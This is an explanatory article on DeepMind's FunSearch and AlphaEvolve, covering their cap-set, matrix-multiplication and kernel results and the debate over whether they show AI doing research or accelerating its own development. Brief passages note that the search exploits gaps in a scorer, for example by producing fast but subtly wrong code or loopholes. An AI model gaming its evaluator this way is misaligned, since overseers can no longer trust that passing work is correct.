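# FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as evidence about AI automating science

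## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work and what they found

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for new algorithms and mathematical objects by repeatedly rewriting programs. DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In both systems, a large language model proposes a program, and ordinary software runs it and scores the result. FunSearch found a larger example of a well-studied combinatorial object than mathematicians had known. AlphaEvolve improved a range of published mathematical records, and Google used some of the code it produced in data centres and in training its own models. Forecasters and commentators now cite both systems in arguments over whether AI can do original research and whether it already speeds up its own development.

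The approach descends from genetic programming, in which researchers keep a population of programs, alter them at random and breed from the ones that do best. Designing useful alterations was always the hard part, because random edits mostly break code. A language model has learned the common patterns of human code, so its edits are better than random ones. In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites programs, a scorer ranks them, and the best become material for the next round.

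The evaluator is the program, usually written by people, that runs a candidate and returns a score. A scored problem is one that somebody has fixed in advance and whose solutions a program can quickly check and rank. Ranking demands more than checking, because the score must also show how close a failed candidate came. A logic puzzle with hundreds of conditions suits the method well, because the evaluator can count how many conditions a candidate meets. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), who introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, considered theorem proving out of its reach because they saw no clear way to give a useful score to an incomplete proof.

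### One round of the loop

FunSearch's best-known test is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest cap set in a grid whose points have *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where lines wrap round at the edges. Equivalently, no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate, counting modulo 3. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, too many for any computer to try every subset, but checking a proposed cap set is still easy.

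Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote the evaluator and a skeleton, which is the fixed part of the program. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The search may change only the function that assigns priorities, which at first gives every point the same priority.

To build a prompt, the system draws two earlier versions of the function from its database. It labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, then adds the header of a version 2 with no body.

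The language model writes the missing function body. FunSearch used Codey, a coding model from Google's PaLM 2 family. Its weights stayed frozen throughout, so everything a run accumulates is stored in the database of programs.

The evaluator runs the whole procedure with the new function in it. It discards programs that crash, exceed their time or memory limits, or return something invalid, and scores the rest by the size of the cap set they produce. This step filters out the plausible nonsense that language models often produce, because the evaluator can check definitively whether a set contains three points on a line.

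*Selection.* The database keeps several separate populations, called islands, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over everywhere. To build the next prompt the system picks an island at random and groups its programs by their scores on the test inputs. It then picks group *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and $T$ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At a low temperature the best group wins almost every time; at a high one weaker groups get a chance. The temperature sinks as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value. Within a group, shorter programs have better odds. Every four hours the system wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from the best program of a surviving island.

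FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. A typical run used 15 copies of the model in parallel with 150 evaluators, which ran on ordinary processors.

### What FunSearch found in 2023

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached that size, so a single run would very probably have found nothing new. The output was a short program that generates the set, and the researchers could simplify it by hand into an explicit construction.

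The capacity is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. Formally, it is $C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$, where $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, but the 512-point set gives only $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$, below the previous best of 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Their first discovery raised the lower bound to 2.2184. They read the program behind it, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric sets, and the bound then rose to 2.2202. All 15 runs on admissible sets beat the old bound, a far higher success rate than in the direct search for cap sets. The paper describes the gain as the largest in 20 years,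 but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound the paper cites, 2.756.

In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the team tested how much the language model contributed. They replaced it with hand-designed random edits and generated more than 50 million programs this way. Every such run fell at least 240 vectors short of a 3,003-vector admissible set that the full system completed in two runs out of five. The search also failed to complete the set when the team kept the language model but removed the evolution, so that the model only ever received the initial prompt. The team estimated that reproducing one such experiment on rented hardware would cost $800 to $1,400.

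The second main result concerns online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and a rule must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which picks the first bin with room, and best fit, which picks the bin that the item fills most nearly. Starting from best fit, the search found a rule that uses a nearly full bin only when the item fits very tightly and otherwise picks a bin that will have more space left. On the standard test set where it improved least, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum and the new rule used 5.30% more. With 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles real scheduling loads, best fit used 3.79% more and the new rule 0.03% more. All ten repeat runs on Weibull data beat both standard rules.

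That margin should be read with caution because first fit and best fit are general rules that ignore which item sizes are common, while FunSearch developed its rule using data of the same kind as the test data. Older genetic programming had already matched both rules, and versions that stored information about earlier items had beaten best fit. The result is still of practical interest because people who run schedulers often know what their workload looks like.

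These findings date from 2023 and from a model that is now several generations old. The 512-point set is still the best in eight dimensions in the table of records in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). Holden also shows that reflecting a classical 236-point cap set produces a nine-dimensional one with two layers equivalent to FunSearch's set, so a short construction by other means gives the same object. *X-evolve* (2025), which also combines a language model with evolution, raised the capacity bound slightly to 2.2203. In November 2026, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) raised it past 2.2292 with a new way of lifting cap sets into higher dimensions. The total increase since FunSearch is about four times the increase FunSearch made.

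### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop but loosens nearly every restriction on it. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), compares the two as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | an entire file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
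| Testing one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one ordinary processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators (chips built for AI work) |
| Language models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | the best available; better ones help |
| Material in the prompt | earlier programs only | also scores, outputs, instructions and background literature |
| What it optimises | one score | several scores at once |

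The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The model then returns edits that each specify a passage to find and its replacement, so it can change a long program without copying all of it out. DeepMind used two models together: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, to produce many suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is more capable, to produce occasional better ones. The system runs easy tests first and drops weak programs before the more demanding tests. Because it has fewer samples to test, it can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

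A more important change for the mathematics is that AlphaEvolve, on most of its mathematical problems, evolves programs that search for an object, whereas FunSearch evolved programs that build one directly. Each candidate program receives the best construction so far and a time limit, for instance 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the construction it reaches. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model can thus produce a program that searches millions of possibilities without using a language model. Early programs in a run tend to make large improvements to a crude construction, and later ones refine it. The drawback is that reading the winning program often reveals little about why its answer is good.

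The comparison in the table comes from AlphaEvolve's own developers, but outside experience supports at least one row of it. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) used an open version of FunSearch, with roughly $10 of calls to a model from the company Mistral, and reports no noticeable improvement from switching to larger models. With AlphaEvolve, the choice of model did matter, though how much depended on the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that on an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

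### AlphaEvolve's results of May 2025

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Many of the known constructions are probably already the best possible, so a match is not necessarily a failure. The improvements varied widely in size. In one hexagon-packing problem, the edge of the outer hexagon shrank from 4.000 to 3.942, and in Paul Erdős's problem on overlapping sets, the bound moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems and advised on how to pose them.

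AlphaEvolve's result on matrix multiplication drew the most attention. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, and using his method both on the grid and within the blocks, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's search led to a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to smaller blocks of a large matrix, so the number of multiplications for an *N*×*N* matrix grows as about $N^{2.792}$ instead of $N^{2.807}$.

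The language model found this method indirectly, by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. Every multiplication scheme of this type corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, and each piece requires one multiplication. The team supplied a standard optimisation program that looks for these splittings. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve rewrote much of it, including the optimiser, the starting values and the measure of error. The evaluator scored each version by the fewest pieces it reached and by the share of random starts that reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers so that the final scheme is exact. The same approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

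Strassen's record of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years, but only under conditions that Novikov and colleagues spell out. Schemes with fewer multiplications already existed, though they cannot be applied block by block, and an earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. By June 2025, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, had converted the new scheme, which needed complex numbers, into one that uses only ordinary fractions.

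In geometry, AlphaEvolve improved a bound on the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record and the most known as of May 2025.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing. Some of this work involves kernels, which are small, heavily used pieces of code that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a chip. Novikov and colleagues report four applications.

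- **Data-centre scheduling.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, capacity that would otherwise sit stranded on machines short of either memory or processor time. If *c* and *m* are the fractions of a machine's free processor time and free memory that a job would take, the rule scores the machine as $-(c + m + m/c + c/m)$, which favours machines with ample and balanced room. The team evolved it in a simulator and checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used.
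- **Training Gemini.** A better rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into tiles made the kernels in question 23% faster on average and reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1%. The white paper puts the engineering work that this replaced at several months and the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), at weeks; both give days for the automated version.
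- **Chip design.** The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit, Google's own AI chip. Standard design software further down the line caught the same saving independently.
- **FlashAttention.** This kernel performs the central computation of most current language models. AlphaEvolve's edits to the low-level code made it 32% faster in one configuration, or "up to" 32.5% in the announcement's wording, and sped up the code around it by 15%.

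### Developments to November 2026

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them from the original set. It again matched the best known answer in most cases, beat it in several and fell short in others. They also asked it for a program that works at every size of a problem instead of one size. For a question about finite fields, this produced a general construction. A second DeepMind system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned that proof into one a computer can check.

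Open-source successors, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, had appeared by then, so the method no longer depended on DeepMind's code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmark problems. *GigaEvo* (2025) slightly improved one of AlphaEvolve's packing results but could not beat the known 840 spheres for the kissing number in 12 dimensions.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google opened the system to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) ask users for a working program to start from and an evaluator, and relay customers' own reports of success, such as a doubling of training throughput at the payments company Klarna.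 A good evaluator takes effort to build, InfoQ (2026) noted, because the search will exploit any property the scoring leaves out, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. Experts in one study, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), spent many months refining what they asked AlphaEvolve for.

DeepMind has since applied a stricter kind of evaluator to quantum computing. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents, running on Gemini 4, that look for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. The agents write both an algorithm and a proof that it does its job within a stated resource limit, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the pair. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports resource reductions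 of 2.49-fold to 290-fold, depending on the task. These reductions are calculated, and the team has not demonstrated them on a quantum computer.

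## The conclusions people have drawn from these results

People usually cite FunSearch or AlphaEvolve to support one of three conclusions: that language models can do original research, that AI already speeds up its own development, or that automated research will come sooner than most people thought. These conclusions often appear together, but they need different evidence. A larger cap set is relevant to whether language models can do research, but hardly relevant to how fast AI develops. A faster kernel in Gemini's training matters for the pace of AI development even if any good engineer could have written it. Neither result should lead forecasters to predict a given level of AI capability sooner if they had already expected results like it.

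In DeepMind's announcement of 14 May 2025, Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch showed "for the first time" that language models can write functions that help to discover "new and provably correct knowledge" on an open scientific problem. They also write that AlphaEvolve "is accelerating AI performance and research velocity". They expect the system to improve along with language models and believe it could be "transformative" in fields such as materials science and drug discovery, but they give no date for automated research. They add that the solution must be one that can be described as an algorithm and verified automatically, a condition that is easily left out when others repeat the claims.

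### Whether language models can do original research

Before AlphaEvolve, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why models that have memorised practically all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025) repeated the question and added that Patel had received no good answers. In 2023 the blogger had answered that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 the blogger was less sure.

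Patel was still pursuing the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI 2027* (3 April 2025). He interviewed Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo about their scenario of the same name, which traces month by month how AI capabilities might explode by 2027. The episode includes a chapter of about ten minutes titled "Why LLMs aren't making discoveries".

AlphaEvolve, which appeared six weeks later, answers a slightly different question from Patel's, although it looked like an answer at the time. FunSearch, which had been public for over a year when the blog post appeared, also answers a slightly different question. Patel asked why a model does not notice connections among the facts it has memorised. Both systems reached their results by evolutionary program search, and a record reached this way need not involve noticing a connection between known facts.

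The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science. In the interview, *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, the host asked whether AlphaEvolve was the "watershed moment" for novel discoveries by AI. Kohli called it "certainly a key sort of milestone" and said that a language model can discover new algorithms "when coupled with a harness", meaning the evaluator and the search procedure around the model. Some of the credit belongs to this loop, which can solve problems that language models often cannot solve directly, according to *Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*.

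To get from a search result to the conclusion that language models can do original research, one needs these premises, with the decisive one in italics:

1. The result is new, and people had looked for something like it.
2. The language model made a difference, so that the same search with a cheaper source of edits would have failed.
3. *The task that the system performed is representative of research.*

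AlphaEvolve came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and Abram, two writers on AI risk. In the debate, Tsvi asks why some people are so confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will arrive soon. One commenter was surprised that the debate had not mentioned AlphaEvolve, whose solutions the commenter called novel in the sense that there is no record of any human having proposed them. The commenter granted that people had built a lot of scaffolding around the model and that the answers were easy to verify, but argued that AlphaEvolve still proved that language models can generate novel solutions. The commenter thought this was a key point in deciding whether incremental improvements to such models could lead to AGI.

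A sceptical reply asked for details, including whether the system would have worked without the language model. The commenter took this to mean whether people could have found the same solutions with enough time and effort, and answered that they most likely could. That answer does not address whether the model contributed. The model did make a difference on at least one problem, admissible sets, where FunSearch's results were much worse when random edits replaced the model.

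The sceptic then asked whether any of AlphaEvolve's improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", apparently meaning the parts of a problem that can be solved by systematic calculation. The commenter did not think so. The sceptic replied that the results were therefore little evidence about AGI. Opening up new domains to this kind of work "does weakly indicate something, but it's a very fuzzy signal", the sceptic said, while a model that came up with its own mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong indicator of general intelligence.

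Another participant, who disagrees with Tsvi about how far such methods can go, agreed that AlphaEvolve did not settle their disagreement. This participant thinks language models can obviously improve a brute-force search by proposing likelier candidates, but that AlphaEvolve gives no clear evidence of how far this approach can go.

The choice of problems gives the sceptics some support. When the task is to arrange spheres around a sphere or hexagons inside a hexagon, a program can try enormous numbers of positions. Readers can't tell from a record-breaking result alone how much of the gain came from a good idea and how much from computing power. The matrix multiplication result is stronger evidence of the model's contribution, since AlphaEvolve rewrote much of the search program itself, but a person had still supplied a working program and a measure of success.

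Months later, a reader asked in the same thread whether newer examples had changed the sceptic's mind. The examples were AI contributions to two problems posed by Paul Erdős, numbers 205 and 1051, and a paper about an inequality that its author had discovered and proved in collaboration with AI. The sceptic answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate". The sceptic regards "doing research" as a poor category, much like "programming", which covers both adjusting a user interface and inventing an algorithm. On this view, success at some tasks in such a category is weak evidence about the hardest ones, and proving something new is a broader and easier target than thinking of a concept that other mathematicians adopt because they find it interesting.

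This is a fair objection to the premise that AlphaEvolve's tasks are representative. But the sceptic allowed that even an interesting new concept might be possible without much general intelligence, and on that view almost any single achievement can be dismissed as not the part of research that counts. A sceptic who argues this way should name in advance a result that would change their mind. The closest thing to such a result in this thread was mathematicians reading many concepts directly out of a model's reasoning and using them in further theory.

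The way people use AlphaEvolve is also evidence against treating its tasks as representative of open-ended research. Users start each task by entering a question, evaluation criteria and a suggested solution, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The magazine also distinguishes AlphaEvolve from AI agents that review literature and suggest hypotheses, which work at a different point in the scientific process. Open-ended research includes choosing the question, deciding what counts as success and judging whether the result matters, and AlphaEvolve's users do most of this before the search begins.

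Kohli acknowledged these limits in an interview with Sequoia Capital. He said that when several solutions perform equally well, the best one may be the most elegant or the easiest to understand, and that those qualities have no crisp definition. Yet the host introduced the interview by asking what happens when AI "stops just answering questions and starts asking them". The closest match to that description in Kohli's answers is a different DeepMind system, the AI co-scientist, in which several instances of Gemini generate, criticise and rank hypotheses.

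Google's researchers have also been more restrained than some of the coverage. In *AI as a research partner* (30 September 2025), Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan wrote that language models' successes in discovering new theorems and combinatorial structures "have been relatively few". The same post reports that AlphaEvolve found structures that improve results on how hard it is to solve certain optimisation problems even approximately. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had reviewed FunSearch two years earlier, found parts of AlphaEvolve particularly impressive, but he questioned the significance of some of the mathematical results and pointed to "clear inaccuracies and hype" in what had been written about the system.

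By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had helped mathematicians such as Terence Tao solve Erdős problems, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Tao says on the same page that mathematicians can use the tool to quickly test a conjectured inequality for counterexamples, or to check their beliefs about which objects are extreme cases. He says this improves their intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find. This is a real contribution to research, though the mathematician still chooses which conjecture to test.

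### Whether AI already speeds up its own development

In the description of AI Explained's *AI Improves at Self-improving*, a podcast episode about the AlphaEvolve white paper, the presenter wrote that "AI is literally improving the hardware, architectures, data and training methods of AI itself". AlphaEvolve's work inside Google supports part of this claim. It simplified a circuit for a Google chip, which fits the part about hardware, and it produced faster kernels for Gemini's training, which loosely fits the part about training methods. None of the four applications that Novikov and colleagues report changes a model's architecture or the data it learns from. Any support for those parts of the claim would have to come from the five other papers that the episode draws on.

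Novikov and colleagues themselves stress that AlphaEvolve helped to train the language models on which AlphaEvolve runs. The step from there to faster AI development takes the following premises:

1. An AI system's output went into the process that produces AI models.
2. Without the AI system, the improvement would have come later or not at all.
3. *The gain is large enough to change how fast AI as a whole develops.*

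Google's account supports the claim that AlphaEvolve's output went into AI development, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the claim is weak on its own, because computing tools have long helped to build their successors, and people don't generally take this as a sign that progress in computing is about to speed up dramatically. Programmers use compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, to build the next versions of those same compilers. Chip designers run their design software on chips that earlier versions of the software helped to design.

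AlphaEvolve's improvements differ in how likely they were to happen without it. Standard design software independently caught the saving in the chip circuit, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier in the process. Novikov and colleagues claim that AlphaEvolve saved engineering time on the matrix multiplication kernel, which implies that engineers could have done comparable work more slowly. The gain in the FlashAttention code is perhaps the one that people were least likely to pursue themselves, because compilers already optimise that code heavily and engineers do not usually edit it by hand.

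The figures in the announcement do not show how large the gain in "research velocity" was. Each one measures the speed-up of a single piece of work rather than of AI progress as a whole. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time, for instance, would end a 100-day run one day sooner. Novikov and colleagues write that the time saved on kernels allows researchers "to innovate faster", but they do not say how much more research anyone completed. If kernel tuning seldom held up a project, doing it in days instead of weeks would free some engineers without bringing the next model forward by much. The scheduling rule recovers computing capacity for everything that runs in Google's data centres, and AI research is only part of that.

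Sequoia Capital claims more broadly, in its written summary of the Kohli interview, that combining language models with search and evaluation is "already transforming both the pace and nature of scientific progress". Kohli's examples in the interview show that particular problems became solvable or faster to solve, but he gives no measurement of AlphaEvolve's effect on the pace of a whole field.

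Even a substantial gain would not necessarily amount to recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in an AI system makes it better at producing the next. A lasting 1% saving in training cost is worth a lot of money to Google even if it doesn't lead to another saving.

### Whether automated research will come sooner than thought

The conclusion with the most at stake is that AGI will arrive soon, and it is the one people explain least. In the LessWrong debate, Tsvi complains that those who hold this view rarely state their reasoning in full. As he reconstructs it, they accept that AI systems may still do much worse at truly novel or creative tasks, but think the systems have succeeded at new tasks so regularly that current research programmes will very soon produce ones that succeed at creative tasks too. He argues that they give no reason to expect the pattern to continue into creative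 work.

Applied to a search result, the argument has these premises:

1. The result came earlier, or went further, than the forecast had allowed for.
2. *Success will spread from scored problems to the rest of what research requires.*
3. No slower step, such as laboratory work, will hold up the whole.

Tsvi offers several guesses about the unstated assumptions people use to bridge the gap. They may believe that AI has been succeeding at increasingly novel tasks and will continue to do so. Although FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can look like examples of this trend, AlphaEvolve mainly improves on FunSearch in program size and search efficiency. People set the problem and the scoring method beforehand in both systems, so the step from one to the other does not show progress in choosing problems.

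Another possible assumption is that AI only has to help human researchers reach creative AI within a few years, and does not need to be creative itself. AlphaEvolve's kernels are relevant evidence for this, but the argument depends on how much AI helps. Abram similarly thinks he only has to show that the abilities needed for AI research will keep improving fast, not that language models will overcome all their weaknesses. Much of AI research has measurable results, such as the running time of a kernel, and AlphaEvolve does well on problems of that kind. One objection is that if language models cannot make open-ended discoveries, tuning their own code may never give them that ability.

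Tsvi bases his own view on a comparison with evolution, which helps explain why an evolutionary system did not impress the sceptics. He holds that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through a very rich search with very rich feedback on how well a given design lets a mind grow over a lifetime of experience. AlphaEvolve also searches by variation and selection, but its feedback is a score for something narrow, such as the number of multiplications in a scheme. Success under such a score is weak evidence about whether anyone could write an evaluator for good research in general.

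Abram's forecast also shows that one such result may matter little to a timeline. Tsvi reports that Abram gives a probability of around 50% to fast, unbounded, recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029. The evidence Abram names includes the arguments of AI 2027 and OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. He did not cite AlphaEvolve, which surprised the commenter. He also admits that his median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Tsvi and single-digit years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. Because his forecast varies so much, it is hard to say how much any one mathematical record should change it.

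AI 2027 was public by the time of Patel's interview on 3 April 2025, and DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May. The original scenario could not have drawn on that announcement, so it is a mistake to present AlphaEvolve as evidence it was based on. Readers can still use AlphaEvolve to check whether events are following the scenario, but they would need to know what the scenario led readers to expect by mid-2025.

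How surprising the result was depends on who was forecasting. The newsletter *AI #116*, written soon after the announcement, described the period as the calm before the next storm in AI progress and named AlphaEvolve as the exception. Yet Google had already been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year. Any effect the rule had on the pace of AI was therefore already part of the trend that forecasters were extrapolating, and adding it again would count it twice. But outsiders also learned that DeepMind had been using such a system for at least a year before telling them, which is a reason to suspect that laboratories' private work is ahead of what they publish. Someone can therefore take very short timelines more seriously after AlphaEvolve and still think that its problems were close to exhaustive search.

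Kohli told Sequoia Capital that a computational model's results have to be validated in the real world unless the model is trusted as a perfect description of reality. In materials science, one of the fields that Novikov and colleagues hope to transform, that can mean making and testing the material. Waiting for laboratory results each time would be difficult in a search that needs thousands of evaluations.

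Each of the claims below would follow from the result cited if someone could establish the premise in the last column.

| Claimant | Result cited | Conclusion drawn | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 | FunSearch's discoveries of 2023 | Language models can help to discover new knowledge on an open problem | None for this claim; "can do original research" would also require that the task is representative of research |
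| Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 | Faster kernels and 1% less training time for Gemini | AlphaEvolve is accelerating "research velocity" | The time and computing saved led to noticeably more research |
| AI Explained | AlphaEvolve's work on chips and training | AI is improving AI itself | For faster AI development: the gains are large and would not have come anyway |
| Sequoia Capital, in its summary | AlphaEvolve and related DeepMind systems | AI is already changing the pace of science | Gains on selected problems add up to faster progress in whole fields |
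| Commenter under Tsvi's post | AlphaEvolve's new mathematical solutions | Language models can produce novel solutions, a crux for whether improving them leads to AGI | Success carries over to problems without a ready-made score |
| Sceptic in the same thread | The same solutions | A weak and fuzzy signal about AGI | Results like these would be almost as likely if AGI were far off |
| Abram, as reported by Tsvi | Neither system; o1 and AI 2027 instead | About 50% for self-improving general intelligence by 2029 | The abilities needed for AI research keep improving fast, and they are enough |

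## Finding out what people supplied

Whether a record set with AlphaEvolve counts as original research depends on how much of the research AlphaEvolve did. Readers can often work this out from the published papers by dividing the research into seven steps: choosing the question, stating it precisely, writing the evaluator, generating candidates, testing them, interpreting the outcome and judging its worth. For each step, they can note whether people, AlphaEvolve or other software did it, or write "not reported" if the paper leaves this out. Runs in which people withheld one of their contributions are also useful, because they show whether the result depended on it.

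### One record, step by step

A difference basis for the numbers 1 to *n* is a set of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to *n* is the difference between two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for the numbers 1 to 6, with 6 − 4 giving 2 and 4 − 1 giving 3. Mathematicians look for small sets that cover long ranges. They score a set by dividing the square of its size by *n*, and lower scores are better. The four-member set scores 4²/6 ≈ 2.667. Mathematicians have proved that no set can score below about 2.434. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to lower the record to 2.6390.

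| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A literature-search tool built on Gemini 2.5 suggested it; people decided to pursue it |
| Stating it precisely | Earlier mathematicians defined the ratio; the team asked AlphaEvolve for a number *n* and a set that covers 1 to *n* |
| Writing the evaluator | Not reported for this problem; usually the user |
| Generating candidates | AlphaEvolve, after people gave it code for a known construction |
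| Testing them | Ordinary software |
| Interpreting the outcome | The team published the set without explaining why it does well |
| Judging its worth | The team, who call the improvement substantial |

Without expert advice, AlphaEvolve did not beat the old record. The team then gave it correct code for generating Singer difference sets, a classical construction in which every nonzero remainder modulo a suitable number occurs exactly once as a difference. With that code, AlphaEvolve closed about 8% of the gap between the old record and the proven limit. The new record therefore depended on people recognising which known idea was relevant. AlphaEvolve's own contribution is harder to judge, because the team does not report what a conventional optimiser would have achieved from the same code.

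An AI system suggested the question, a step many readers would expect a person to take. But a literature search mostly finds questions that mathematicians have already posed, and people still decided that this one was worth trying.

The division of labour was different in the work on approximation that Nagda and colleagues describe, where AlphaEvolve contributed to the testing as well as the search. One problem, MAX-4-CUT, is to split the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Earlier researchers had proved that getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best split is intractable in general, and the new result lowers that factor to 0.987. People already had the proof framework, which turns any suitable small network, called a gadget, into a theorem about networks of every size. AlphaEvolve found a better gadget, with 19 points and some links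 weighted up to 1,429 times as heavily as others. It also made the checking program 10,000 times faster, though the researchers still checked the final gadgets with the original, slow program.

### Turning a question into a score

Writing an evaluator can take more work than it seems to, because a question that is clear to a mathematician may not come with a score that can guide a search. The obvious score for the kissing number is the number of spheres, but this doesn't measure how close an invalid arrangement is to being valid. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres beforehand and penalised overlaps. Two spheres of radius 1 touch when their centres are 2 apart, so a pair at a smaller distance *d* adds 2 − *d* to the penalty. The search tries to reduce the total to zero. Because computers round numbers, the team accepted totals below roughly $10^{-20}$ and used a mathematical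 argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

Other users of AlphaEvolve also describe needing an evaluator that gives a smooth score. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), the evaluator encodes the mathematics of the problem and measures how far a candidate is from being correct. Bérczi warns that without such a score, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes.

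*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is a study by DeepMind researchers of how mathematicians do this work. The researchers spent nine months developing a web interface for AlphaEvolve with experts inside the company, including theoretical mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, and then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. These were faculty members and senior researchers at US and European universities, and some rarely wrote code. In an initial 45-minute session, the team helped each participant formulate a first research question. After that, participants chose their own problems and could ask the developers for help in a shared channel. The researchers interviewed participants after three or four weeks, and analysed the channel's messages and the records of more than 2,300 experiments.

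Experts inside the company spent many months learning what to ask for. They usually started with a clear mathematical aim, but had to discover unstated constraints and find scores that would lead the search to valid solutions. On the kissing number, for instance, they learned to ask for a time-limited search program instead of an arrangement. The developers put such lessons into the instructions for an AI assistant, which drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator from an outside mathematician's short description. A second AI tool checked the draft for known loopholes. The outside mathematicians therefore benefited from months of work that a record of their own hours would not include.

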